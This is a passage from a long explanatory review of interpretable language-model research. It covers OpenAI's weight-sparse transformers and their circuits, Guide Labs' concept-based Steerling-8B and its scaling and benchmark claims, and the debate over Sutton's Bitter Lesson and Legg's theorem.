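The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine. Some nodes in the circuit respond to the same thing throughout the training data, but others do not. This interpretation therefore fully explains the nodes' role in this task but doesn't cover everything they do.

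### Counting brackets

Another task is to end a list with one closing bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. The model uses a detector for opening brackets. One attention head weights all earlier tokens about equally, so it computes the average of the detector's values, which is roughly the share of tokens that are opening brackets. A second head activates only if that average is high enough, and the model then predicts two closing brackets.

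Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model correctly predicts a single bracket. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, so the model should wrongly predict a single bracket. Stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, where the model predicts two closing brackets instead of one.

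Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the full model, and both worked. This is the best evidence in the paper, because they used their interpretation of the model to predict mistakes on new inputs. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, but this is weaker evidence about how dense models count brackets, since a small model could fail on long lists for other reasons.

The people who made the prediction had also designed the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, in which people predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation. Gao and colleagues do not report such a test.

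The researchers read only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took roughly a researcher-day. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. To simplify the bracket circuit, they removed some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate, and they warn that this can hide superposition. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

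### Circuits that the full model does not use

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. Drori demonstrated this with a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a phrase with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. Selecting which of thousands of nodes to switch off can create a mechanism that the full model never used.

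In another test, the correct pronoun matched the first of two people in a sentence, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman. On these, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second person mentioned. Many of the pruned circuits evidently did this, because they failed when both people were the same sex, while the full model was right in 81% of those cases.

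Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. The replication also froze switched-off nodes at zero instead of at their average because this gave smaller circuits, though Drori thinks using averages might have made the circuits more faithful. The objection means that circuit size alone is a poor measure of readability, and Gao and colleagues did not interpret the circuits by hand for 17 of the 20 tasks. It does not undermine their bracket predictions, which they tested on the full model.

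### Capability against readability

Among sparse models of the same total size, those with more zeros had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. This is a direct example of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Gao and colleagues plot the two measures against each other, and the best combinations form a frontier.

Making the models wider allowed them to be both more capable and easier to read. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has more possible arrangements of those weights. For example, four nonzero weights can be arranged in 1,820 ways in a matrix with 16 entries, but in 635,376 ways in one with 64. Each unit also has fewer connections on average. Training on more text improved predictions too, but it generally made the circuits larger and so harder to read.

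Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. Even the small GPT-2 model that beat CRATE-α on text has more nonzero weights than that.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, to train and to run. According to the paper's appendix, AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered rather than packed in solid blocks, so the chip processes them much more slowly. Better software would help, but the researchers think that even specially designed chips could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because moving each weight separately takes extra wiring.

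They conclude that such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. The developers of Steerling-8B, a language model built around named concepts, are more optimistic about their own design and claim that making it readable carries a roughly fixed penalty.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Even if sparse models cannot replace dense ones, they might help to explain them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges". At each stage of the computation, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back. Training pushes the pair to match the dense model's predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

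The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then calculated the change that would make the sparse model's channel for the type of mark indicate a single mark instead. When they applied this change to the dense model through the bridge, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line ending in `return True` like one ending in `while True`, which needs a colon. The model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

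These results show that a readable part of the sparse model can help identify something that affects the dense model's output, but they do not show that both models perform the same steps. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses a different method, which makes the attention of an already trained model sparse, and finds that the new circuits overlapped with GPT-2's original ones by only about 40% to 50%. The researchers expected this because they wanted to reorganise the computation, but it would be a problem for anyone using the sparse version to explain the original.

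### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of text.

The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for where the weight mattered, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage to the predictions, and if restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%. The researchers excluded rules that applied to more than half the text, because a rule that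 always applied would undo all the damage without explaining what the weight does.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that passed on the original text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to pass the stricter test. The study's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%, but about 10% to 15% is the safer estimate.

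Most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of all parameters have an explanation, but they are counting the zero weights, which do nothing. They also note that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. However, the rules were limited to nearby tokens, so the test would miss a weight that tracks, say, whether a passage is about a person.

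### Cheaper ways to find small circuits

Sparse training is less attractive if researchers can find small circuits in ordinary models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control how a dense model made verbs agree with their subjects. This required no extra training of the model, but a list of 100 neurons is harder to follow than a diagram with nine edges.

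Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight matrix in the layers of a trained GPT-2 with the product of two sparse matrices. After further training, the new version had a validation loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, not counting those used to train GPT-2, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

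On two of four tasks, the two versions had circuits of roughly similar size. On the other two, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch did little or no harm, so the pruning had not found the parts that model depended on. About a third of that model's weights were nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models. The study therefore shows a cheaper way to get moderately sparse models, but it does not test OpenAI's method at the sparsity that gives the most readable circuits.

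### A scientific instrument

In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the OpenAI paper's lead author, says that having to train a special model is a downside, which the team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. On this view, a sparse model is something to study, so its high running cost matters much less than it would in a commercial product.

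Researchers can check post-hoc explanation methods on a model whose parts are known, which is hard to do on a black box because nobody knows the correct explanation. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model for this purpose in *Sparse Transformer*. It has many nonzero weights, but only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's MLP can be active at once. When a language model used a description of a neuron to predict which passages would activate it, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same validation loss and 50% for guessing.

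Korznikov and colleagues used their model to compare two popular explanation methods. Sparse autoencoders break down a layer's output into simpler features, while transcoders learn to imitate how the layer turns its input into that output. Transcoders found features with an average similarity of 0.71 to the model's real ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders. The researchers supplied both methods with the number of neurons in the layer and the number that could be active. Both methods may do worse on an ordinary model, where researchers would not know these numbers.

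This is a good reason to accept sparse models as tools for testing explanation methods, even though they cannot compete as language models. The case for using them to learn about frontier models is much weaker, because so far it rests mainly on the shared failure with long lists and the two bridge experiments, all in small models. That does not settle whether the approach is worth pursuing further. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which was released in 2020. An explanation of how such a model works would be more convincing if it predicted a surprising failure that researchers then found in much larger dense models.

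## Steerling-8B: a language model trained to route its output through named concepts

Weight-sparse transformers have readable circuits but need far more computation than ordinary models. The startup Guide Labs tried an approach that needs less computation, leaving the network dense and making only its last step readable. Its model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and splits the score of each word it could write into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and nearly all the tests of it. The paper's researchers built the model, so the figures below are the developer's own measurements.

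### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people have named, then bases its prediction on those estimates alone. Suppose such a model identifies birds in photographs, and it estimates "red breast" at 0.9 and "long bill" at 0.1 for one photograph. If it scores robins as 3 × red breast − 2 × long bill, the score is 2.5. A person who can see that the breast is brown can change the 0.9 to 0, which lowers the score to −0.2. Training the model requires labels for the concepts as well as for the birds.

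The network that estimates the concepts is still a black box, and its estimates may encode information that the concepts' names don't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. The arithmetic is still right in such a case, but the concept's name no longer describes what the model uses.

A strict bottleneck also discards everything the named concepts leave out, which often lowers accuracy. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes several ways around this in language models. CB-LLM adds an unnamed channel and trains the model to keep concept information out of it. Backpack models give each word several fixed "sense vectors", one for each shade of meaning, and predict the next word from a weighted sum of them. Codebook Features replaces a network's internal numbers with a few entries from a learned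 list. This needs no labels, but people have to work out what each entry means. CoCoMix trains a model to predict features that a separate program has found, and mixes its predictions back into the computation.

Researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate sizes. In its February 2026 announcement, *Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs calls the model "The First Inherently Interpretable Language Model", but given these predecessors it can be at most the first of its size.

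### Making 33,000 concepts

No list of concepts covered everything a language model reads, so Guide Labs built one, called Atlas:

1. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, read 44 million short passages and tagged each with words or phrases, such as "shiny-mechanics" for a passage about Pokémon. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that did not hang together.
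3. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates and adding a few labels for tone and other attributes left 33,732 concepts.
4. A smaller network learned to assign these concepts to new text and labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages.

The labels are rough. Mistral rated the small network's choices 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means that a concept is moderately present in a passage.

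Madsen and colleagues also asked people whether the concepts made sense. Nine annotators judged 100 concepts, typically three people to each. For each concept, they saw only the words that occur unusually often in passages with that label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less.

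This is reasonable evidence that Mistral names word lists at least as well as people do. But the word lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study does not test whether Steerling-8B uses a concept as its name suggests.

### Splitting one score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is full. For each blank, its 32 layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state h. An ordinary model multiplies h by a list of weights for each word to get that word's score. Steerling-8B first writes the hidden state as a sum:

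h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The module multiplies each concept's learned list of numbers by an activation between 0 and 1. Besides the 33,732 known concepts, the model has 101,196 unknown ones, which have no labels and which it develops during training. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts can contribute at once. The remainder is whatever the contributing concepts do not reproduce.

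Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the weights for the word "flour" are (1, 2):

| Part | Activation × concept's numbers | Result | Contribution to "flour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: baking | 0.9 × (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 1.8 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.6 |
| Known: weather | 0.1 × (0, −2) | (0, −0.2) | −0.4 |
| Unknown concept 17 | 0.5 × (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Remainder | – | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.8 |
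| Total | – | (3, 1) | 5.0 |

The contributions add up exactly to the score the hidden state would have given directly, 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Madsen and colleagues correctly stress that the split involves no approximation, but the remainder guarantees this. Anyone could split an ordinary model's hidden state just as exactly by choosing some lists of numbers and calling whatever is left over the remainder.

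For the same reason, the module is not a true bottleneck after training, because the hidden state passes through it unchanged. Setting the activation for baking to zero while holding the other parts fixed lowers the score by 3.6, but recalculating the remainder brings the score back to 5. The split is informative only if the remainder is small and the concepts match their names. Training encourages both by penalising wrong concept estimates and randomly dropping parts of the remainder.

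### What the scaling study shows

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the module makes models worse by training four families: an ordinary left-to-right language model, a diffusion model, and a version of each with concepts. They gave each family four compute budgets. Within a budget they trained four to six sizes of model, with more text for the smaller ones, and estimated which size would reach the lowest validation loss. They then fitted a curve of the form

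lowest loss = a × compute^α

An exponent α of −0.060 means that ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 13%, and −0.070 means a cut of 15%. They fitted similar curves for the best model size, and used a more detailed formula to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The ranges are 90% intervals:

| Family | Exponent for loss | Exponent for best size | Loss that would remain |
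|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 or 0.503 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

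An appendix gives both values for the last family's size exponent. The higher one fits the surrounding discussion better.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts shift the exponents by a small, fixed amount and that the performance penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. But they fitted one exponent to each family, so the difference between two families is a single number regardless of the data, and the fit could not have shown that the shift changes with scale.

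A fixed shift in the exponent also doesn't mean a fixed gap in loss. Taken literally, the left-to-right exponents imply that the loss of the model with concepts falls by about 2.3% relative to that of the model without them for every tenfold increase in compute. If its loss started 5% higher, the two would be equal after slightly more than two such increases, and its loss would be lower from then on. The estimates of remaining loss in the last column are just as hard to believe. Remaining loss should mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is, and all the families use the same text, yet adding concepts lowers the estimate from 1.86 to 1.19.

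Madsen and colleagues note a caveat that probably explains both oddities. They used the same list of concepts for every model size, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose main network has about 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with size look too steep.

The study also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe in the abstract. Its budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 250 times the largest budget, and it belongs to only one of the four families.

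That makes Steerling-8B a useful test of the curves. The detailed formula predicted a loss of 2.61, while extending the simpler curve would have given about 2.25. The model reached 2.72. The detailed formula's error of 0.11 is respectable for such a long extrapolation, but it means the model had about 12% more equally likely choices per hidden token than predicted. Steerling-8B also had a different mix of text and a different training schedule from the small models, so the module may not have caused the gap.

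However, this prediction compares a model with concepts to smaller models with concepts, so it cannot measure the penalty from using concepts. That would require a comparison with an 8B model trained in the same way without the module, which Madsen and colleagues do not report. They found no sign of a growing penalty in small models, but nobody has measured the penalty at 8B.

In a test with a smaller model, the remainder was removed so that everything had to pass through known or unknown concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Validation loss also rose. The finished design keeps the remainder, so its small loss in performance depends partly on a channel that nobody can read.

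### Benchmarks

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues compare it with open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times as much compute. All figures in the table are percentages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems. The instruction-tuned versions were trained further to follow requests, and their average covers a different set of tests.

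| Model | MMLU, base | GSM8K, base | Average of 7 tests, base | Average of 6 tests, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

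Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the base model's average is about 10% below the mean of its peers. For the instruction-tuned version, which most people would use, the deficit is 26%. The base model leads LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of its GSM8K score, and without that test it trails both by one or two points. That score was 14.0 until Guide Labs gave the model a final stretch of training with more mathematics.

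Steerling-8B had less compute and a troubled training run, so these gaps do not measure how much readability lowers performance either. Late in the run, the training program hid so much of each passage that the MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak, and later training had to repair the damage. Most of the peers' scores come from their own developers, who may have run the tests differently.

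These are all small models, and most date from 2023 or 2024. Adebayo (2024), Guide Labs' chief executive, notes in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay updated in March 2026, that AI systems have performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The base version of Steerling-8B solves 8% of the problems in Math, a benchmark of much easier competition questions. The best of its peers, LLaDA, solves 31%. The leading models of late 2026 are far better than both, so Steerling-8B competes with opaque models from about three years earlier.

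### How much the names explain

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each score that passes through concepts by dividing the contribution from known and unknown concepts by the total of all three parts, ignoring signs. In the "flour" example, the known concepts contribute 3.2 in total, the unknown concept 1.0 and the remainder 0.8, so the share is 4.2/5, or 84%. Steerling-8B's average share was 87.6% before instruction tuning and 89.3% after it.

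That figure combines the contributions of known and unknown concepts, which are not reported separately. If the known concepts had contributed 0.2 and the unknown ones 4.0, the result would still be 84%, even though the names would explain almost nothing. This could happen because Guide Labs trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones miss. Adebayo reports that some of the unknown concepts represent British spelling, broken text encoding, and the word "you" in six languages. But people had to interpret these concepts after training, which is the kind of post-hoc explanation Guide Labs set out to replace.

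Madsen and colleagues checked the names of the known concepts by looking at which words each concept promotes most strongly. Mistral rated how well those words fitted the name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. A score of 3 means a partial match with many irrelevant words, and 4 means a good match with a little noise. Mistral had also tagged the original text and named the concepts, so its ratings may have been too high.

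The model's average error in detecting concepts is 0.002, where zero is perfect, but this score is less informative than it looks because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. Passages in one of Guide Labs' tests contained about eight concepts on average. At that rate, a program that gave every concept the same probability of 8/33,732 would also have an error of about 0.002.

Even an accurate name may explain little, because most of the concepts are topics. Suppose a concept named "arithmetic" is active when the model completes both "7 × 8 =" and "6 × 9 =". The concept's list of numbers never changes, so if it favours "56" over "54" for the first problem, it also favours "56" for the second, where the answer is "54". To get both right, the model must rely on other concepts, perhaps unnamed, or on the remainder.

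The reasons behind the activations lie in the 32 layers below the module, which are as opaque as those of any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable. To examine earlier processing, they estimate how much each input word influenced the output. Their method gradually changes the numbers representing a word from those of a blank to those of the actual word and adds up the effects on the score. They argue that this suits a diffusion model because it has learned what a blank means. A blank is a better starting point than an arbitrary one, but the model never sees mixtures of blanks and words during training.

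Guide Labs also advertises that users can trace the model's output to its training data. The program averages the hidden states for a passage of output, uses a second network to convert the average into the format used by a third network, and retrieves the most similar of the 11 billion training passages. Adebayo writes that this can show which documents "drove" an output. Madsen and colleagues say more cautiously that it shows similarity, not causation. A passage about the same subject may rank first even if removing it from the training data would not have changed the output.

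Madsen and colleagues also claim that models become easier to understand as they grow, because all four of their measures improved with compute in the small models. Steerling-8B fell slightly short of this trend. Its share for concepts was 87.6%, below the predicted 91.5%, and its word-match score was 3.77, below the predicted 3.87. The overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. This was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula that fits the small models more closely. After instruction tuning, the overlap rose to 2.86.

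### Steering

Guide Labs can push the model's text towards a concept by adding that concept's own list of numbers to the hidden state as the model writes. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates this by steering the text generated from one neutral prompt towards five different subjects. To suppress a concept, the program subtracts the list and lowers the scores of words associated with the concept.

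Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. They used Mistral to rate how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well it read, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so it is low if either rating is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, first version | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
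| Concept described in the prompt, first version | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, first version | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly than prompting does, but the text reads worse, and steering only matches prompting on the combined score. Madsen and colleagues do not report a prompting score for the later version, which might also do better with prompts.

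In the first version, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. They fixed this with training that rewarded the model for activating an added concept and using words typical of it. This training made the model easier to control, but it also weakens steering as evidence about how the model normally works, because the model has learned to respond to this intervention.

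*simulus shortform*, an early outside criticism posted by simulus on the forum LessWrong, touches on the same problem. It objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even when the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This goes too far for the final step, where a concept's contribution is part of the score. But it is a fair worry about the earlier layers, which may determine the answer first and activate concepts to match. The published tests don't rule that out.

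Adebayo reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs cut the share of such outputs from 80% to 29%. This was a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples achieved, but he does not describe the test.

### Who can check it and who uses it

Guide Labs has published the model's weights and the code to run it, so outsiders can repeat the steering tests and work out the separate shares of known and unknown concepts. Repeating the scaling study would be much harder, because Guide Labs did not release the training code and asks people who want to train such models to get in touch. Training Steerling-8B took 320 GPUs about 21 days.

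There are a few signs of use. *Introducing Clarity*, by Plant and Guo (2026), presents a commercial platform built on the instruction-tuned model. The platform opened in June 2026 as a research preview for invited users. Someone apparently unconnected with the company has also put *Steerling-8B Demo* online, where the public can turn concepts up or down and watch the model fill in its blanks.

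## Whether opaque methods were bound to win

Interpretable methods lost most of the contests described so far, though by very different margins, and matched opaque methods in a few. Anyone who claims that opaque methods were bound to win has to explain both the losses and the ties.

| Case | Input | Measure of success | Result for the readable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Ordinary text | Human ratings and automatic scores, which often disagree | Lost in the major languages, ahead on two of three tests from Polish into Silesian |
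| Chess evaluation | Positions on a board | Games won | Lost by about 90 Elo points |
| Weather | Physical quantities on a grid | Average error, with disputes about extremes | Lost on most averages, but agencies still run it |
| Pneumonia, reoffending, credit | Named columns | Error on held-back cases | About level with the black boxes tested |
| TabArena's 51 tables | Named columns | Error on held-back cases | Ahead of random forests overall, well behind foundation models |
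| Mammograms | Pixels | Error on held-back cases | Clearly behind |
| CRATE and KANs | Images, text, formulas | Error on held-back cases | Behind on images and text, about level on smooth formulas |
| Sparse transformers, Steerling-8B | Ordinary text | Validation loss and benchmarks | Behind, or far more expensive for the same ability |

The type of input best predicts how well readable methods do. They did well where each number already had a meaning, such as a patient's age, and badly on pixels and ordinary text. TabArena is the main exception, because foundation models lead there even though the columns have names. Chance also matters, as Rudin's argument about noise would suggest. It plays a large part in who is arrested again and very little in chess.

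The amount of data seems to matter less. A shortage of text helps explain why written rules still do well in Silesian, but an EBM also performed about as well as competing models on the very large heart-disease survey.

A clear goal helps opaque methods because they can train and test against it millions of times. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that a company with a firm definition of quality still has to measure everything that affects quality, or a learning program won't have the data to determine what to change. But lenders also have a clear goal, since they agree on what a missed payment is, and readable models still matched opaque ones in FICO's contest.

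These conditions tend to occur together. Court and hospital datasets have named columns, modest numbers of records and outcomes that depend heavily on chance, while language models learn from vast amounts of unlabelled text. Eight cases are too few to separate the causes.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument that methods based on human knowledge must lose comes from Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. He sees the same sequence throughout 70 years of AI research:

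1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program.
2. The program improves at once, which the researchers find satisfying.
3. Later it stops improving, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. Someone overtakes it with search or learning, two general methods that can use far more computation.

He thinks the underlying cause is the exponential fall in the price of computing. One of his examples is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that used massive search to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Another is a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, in which statistical models beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Machine translation later developed in much the same way.

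But cheaper computing cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose expert knowledge saves a program 99% of its computing, and the price of computing halves every two years. A general program without that knowledge will match today's expert program in about 13 years. By then the expert program can also use cheaper computing, so it should still be ahead. Sutton's argument therefore depends on his third step, that built-in knowledge makes a program worse at using extra computation. This is plausible for translation, since a faster computer does not improve a grammar rule, but less so for chess, where a faster computer lets a program apply its handwritten formula to more positions.

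Sutton is also writing about built-in knowledge, which is different from readability. CORELS searches extensively for a short rule list, and an EBM learns its curves from data. Both are general methods that use computation to produce a readable model, and Sutton's essay doesn't imply that they should lose to opaque methods.

### What the critics add

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who describes himself as an outsider to AI, looked more closely at Deep Blue. The machine searched about 200 million positions per second, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. For instance, a player's own pawn normally blocks their rook, but Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Its designers considered this feature critical in one of the games against Kasparov.

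AlphaZero later did without such features, so the history of chess still supports Sutton in the long run. But Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which is little help to someone choosing a method now.

Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies mainly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Weather forecasting is a fair test because its equations are well known, and the results partly support his view. Learned models overtook the physical ones on most average scores, but they trained on data that a physical model had helped to reconstruct, and a mixture of both kinds did best in the US weather service's tests.

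The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that deep learning has only moved the human work elsewhere. People designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and they also choose the network's structure and label its training examples. Brooks wants researchers to count everything a method requires, including electricity. By his figures, a self-driving car's computers need about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs about 20.

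The ICLR blog post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* extends this criticism to language models. Language models learn from text that people have to write, whereas a chess program can create its own training data by playing against itself. The post quotes Sutton as unsure whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but also take in a lot of human knowledge.

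These are good objections to the idea that computation alone won, but they do little to support the case for white-box models. A network's designers may build a lot of knowledge into its structure and training data and still be unable to interpret what it learned.

### Legg's theorem

Sutton's evidence is historical, but some people find a mathematical reason for the same outcome in a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The theorem is about endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

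Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor p. Ask for its first guess and write down the opposite. Show it that symbol, ask for the next guess, write the opposite again, and continue forever. The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns this sequence.
2. A program that prints the sequence needs only a copy of p and a few lines that reverse its guesses. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the predictor's complexity and c is a constant that is the same for every predictor.
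3. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n. So K(p) + c > n, which means K(p) > n − c.

If a predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last symbol, the procedure produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a very simple pattern that the predictor gets wrong every time.

Legg also showed that a predictor of roughly complexity n is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and uses one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of the programs get stuck, so the predictor stores how many never do and waits for only that many. If n is 1,000, storing that number takes at most about 1,021 bits.

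The theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything, but it does not show that a powerful predictor must be opaque. The predictor in Legg's proof is complex only because it contains one long number. Its method can be described in a paragraph, and the number has a plain meaning, although no general procedure can calculate it. Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to memorise, but it is organised so that readers can find and check one article without knowing the rest.

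The limit also applies to both black-box and white-box models, so it gives neither an advantage. It concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, and few users need such a predictor. A program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random symbols followed by endless zeros, even though the sequence is far more complex than the program. A hospital needs a model that handles the patterns found in patients, and those patterns may be simple.

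### Is the world to blame?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has criticised neural networks as giant inscrutable matrices, and members of the forum LessWrong have argued about whether researchers could have avoided them. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that they probably could not have. 1a3orn notes that all known forms of general intelligence, including brains, consist of huge numbers of simple connected units. Matrices are the easiest of these systems to study because researchers can copy them and read every weight, whereas measuring the strength of a single connection in a brain would be a major undertaking.

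1a3orn also argues that the models are hard to understand mainly because of what they learn. People write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so any model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand, whatever its design.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in a comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a 2025 essay by Cole Wyeth. If the source code of a readable AI contained facts such as "tires are usually black", he argues, it would be enormous, because there are so many such facts and exceptions to them. Otherwise, the code would have to describe a learning method. That code could be fairly simple, as the code for training GPT-3 was, but the facts would end up in whatever the method produced.

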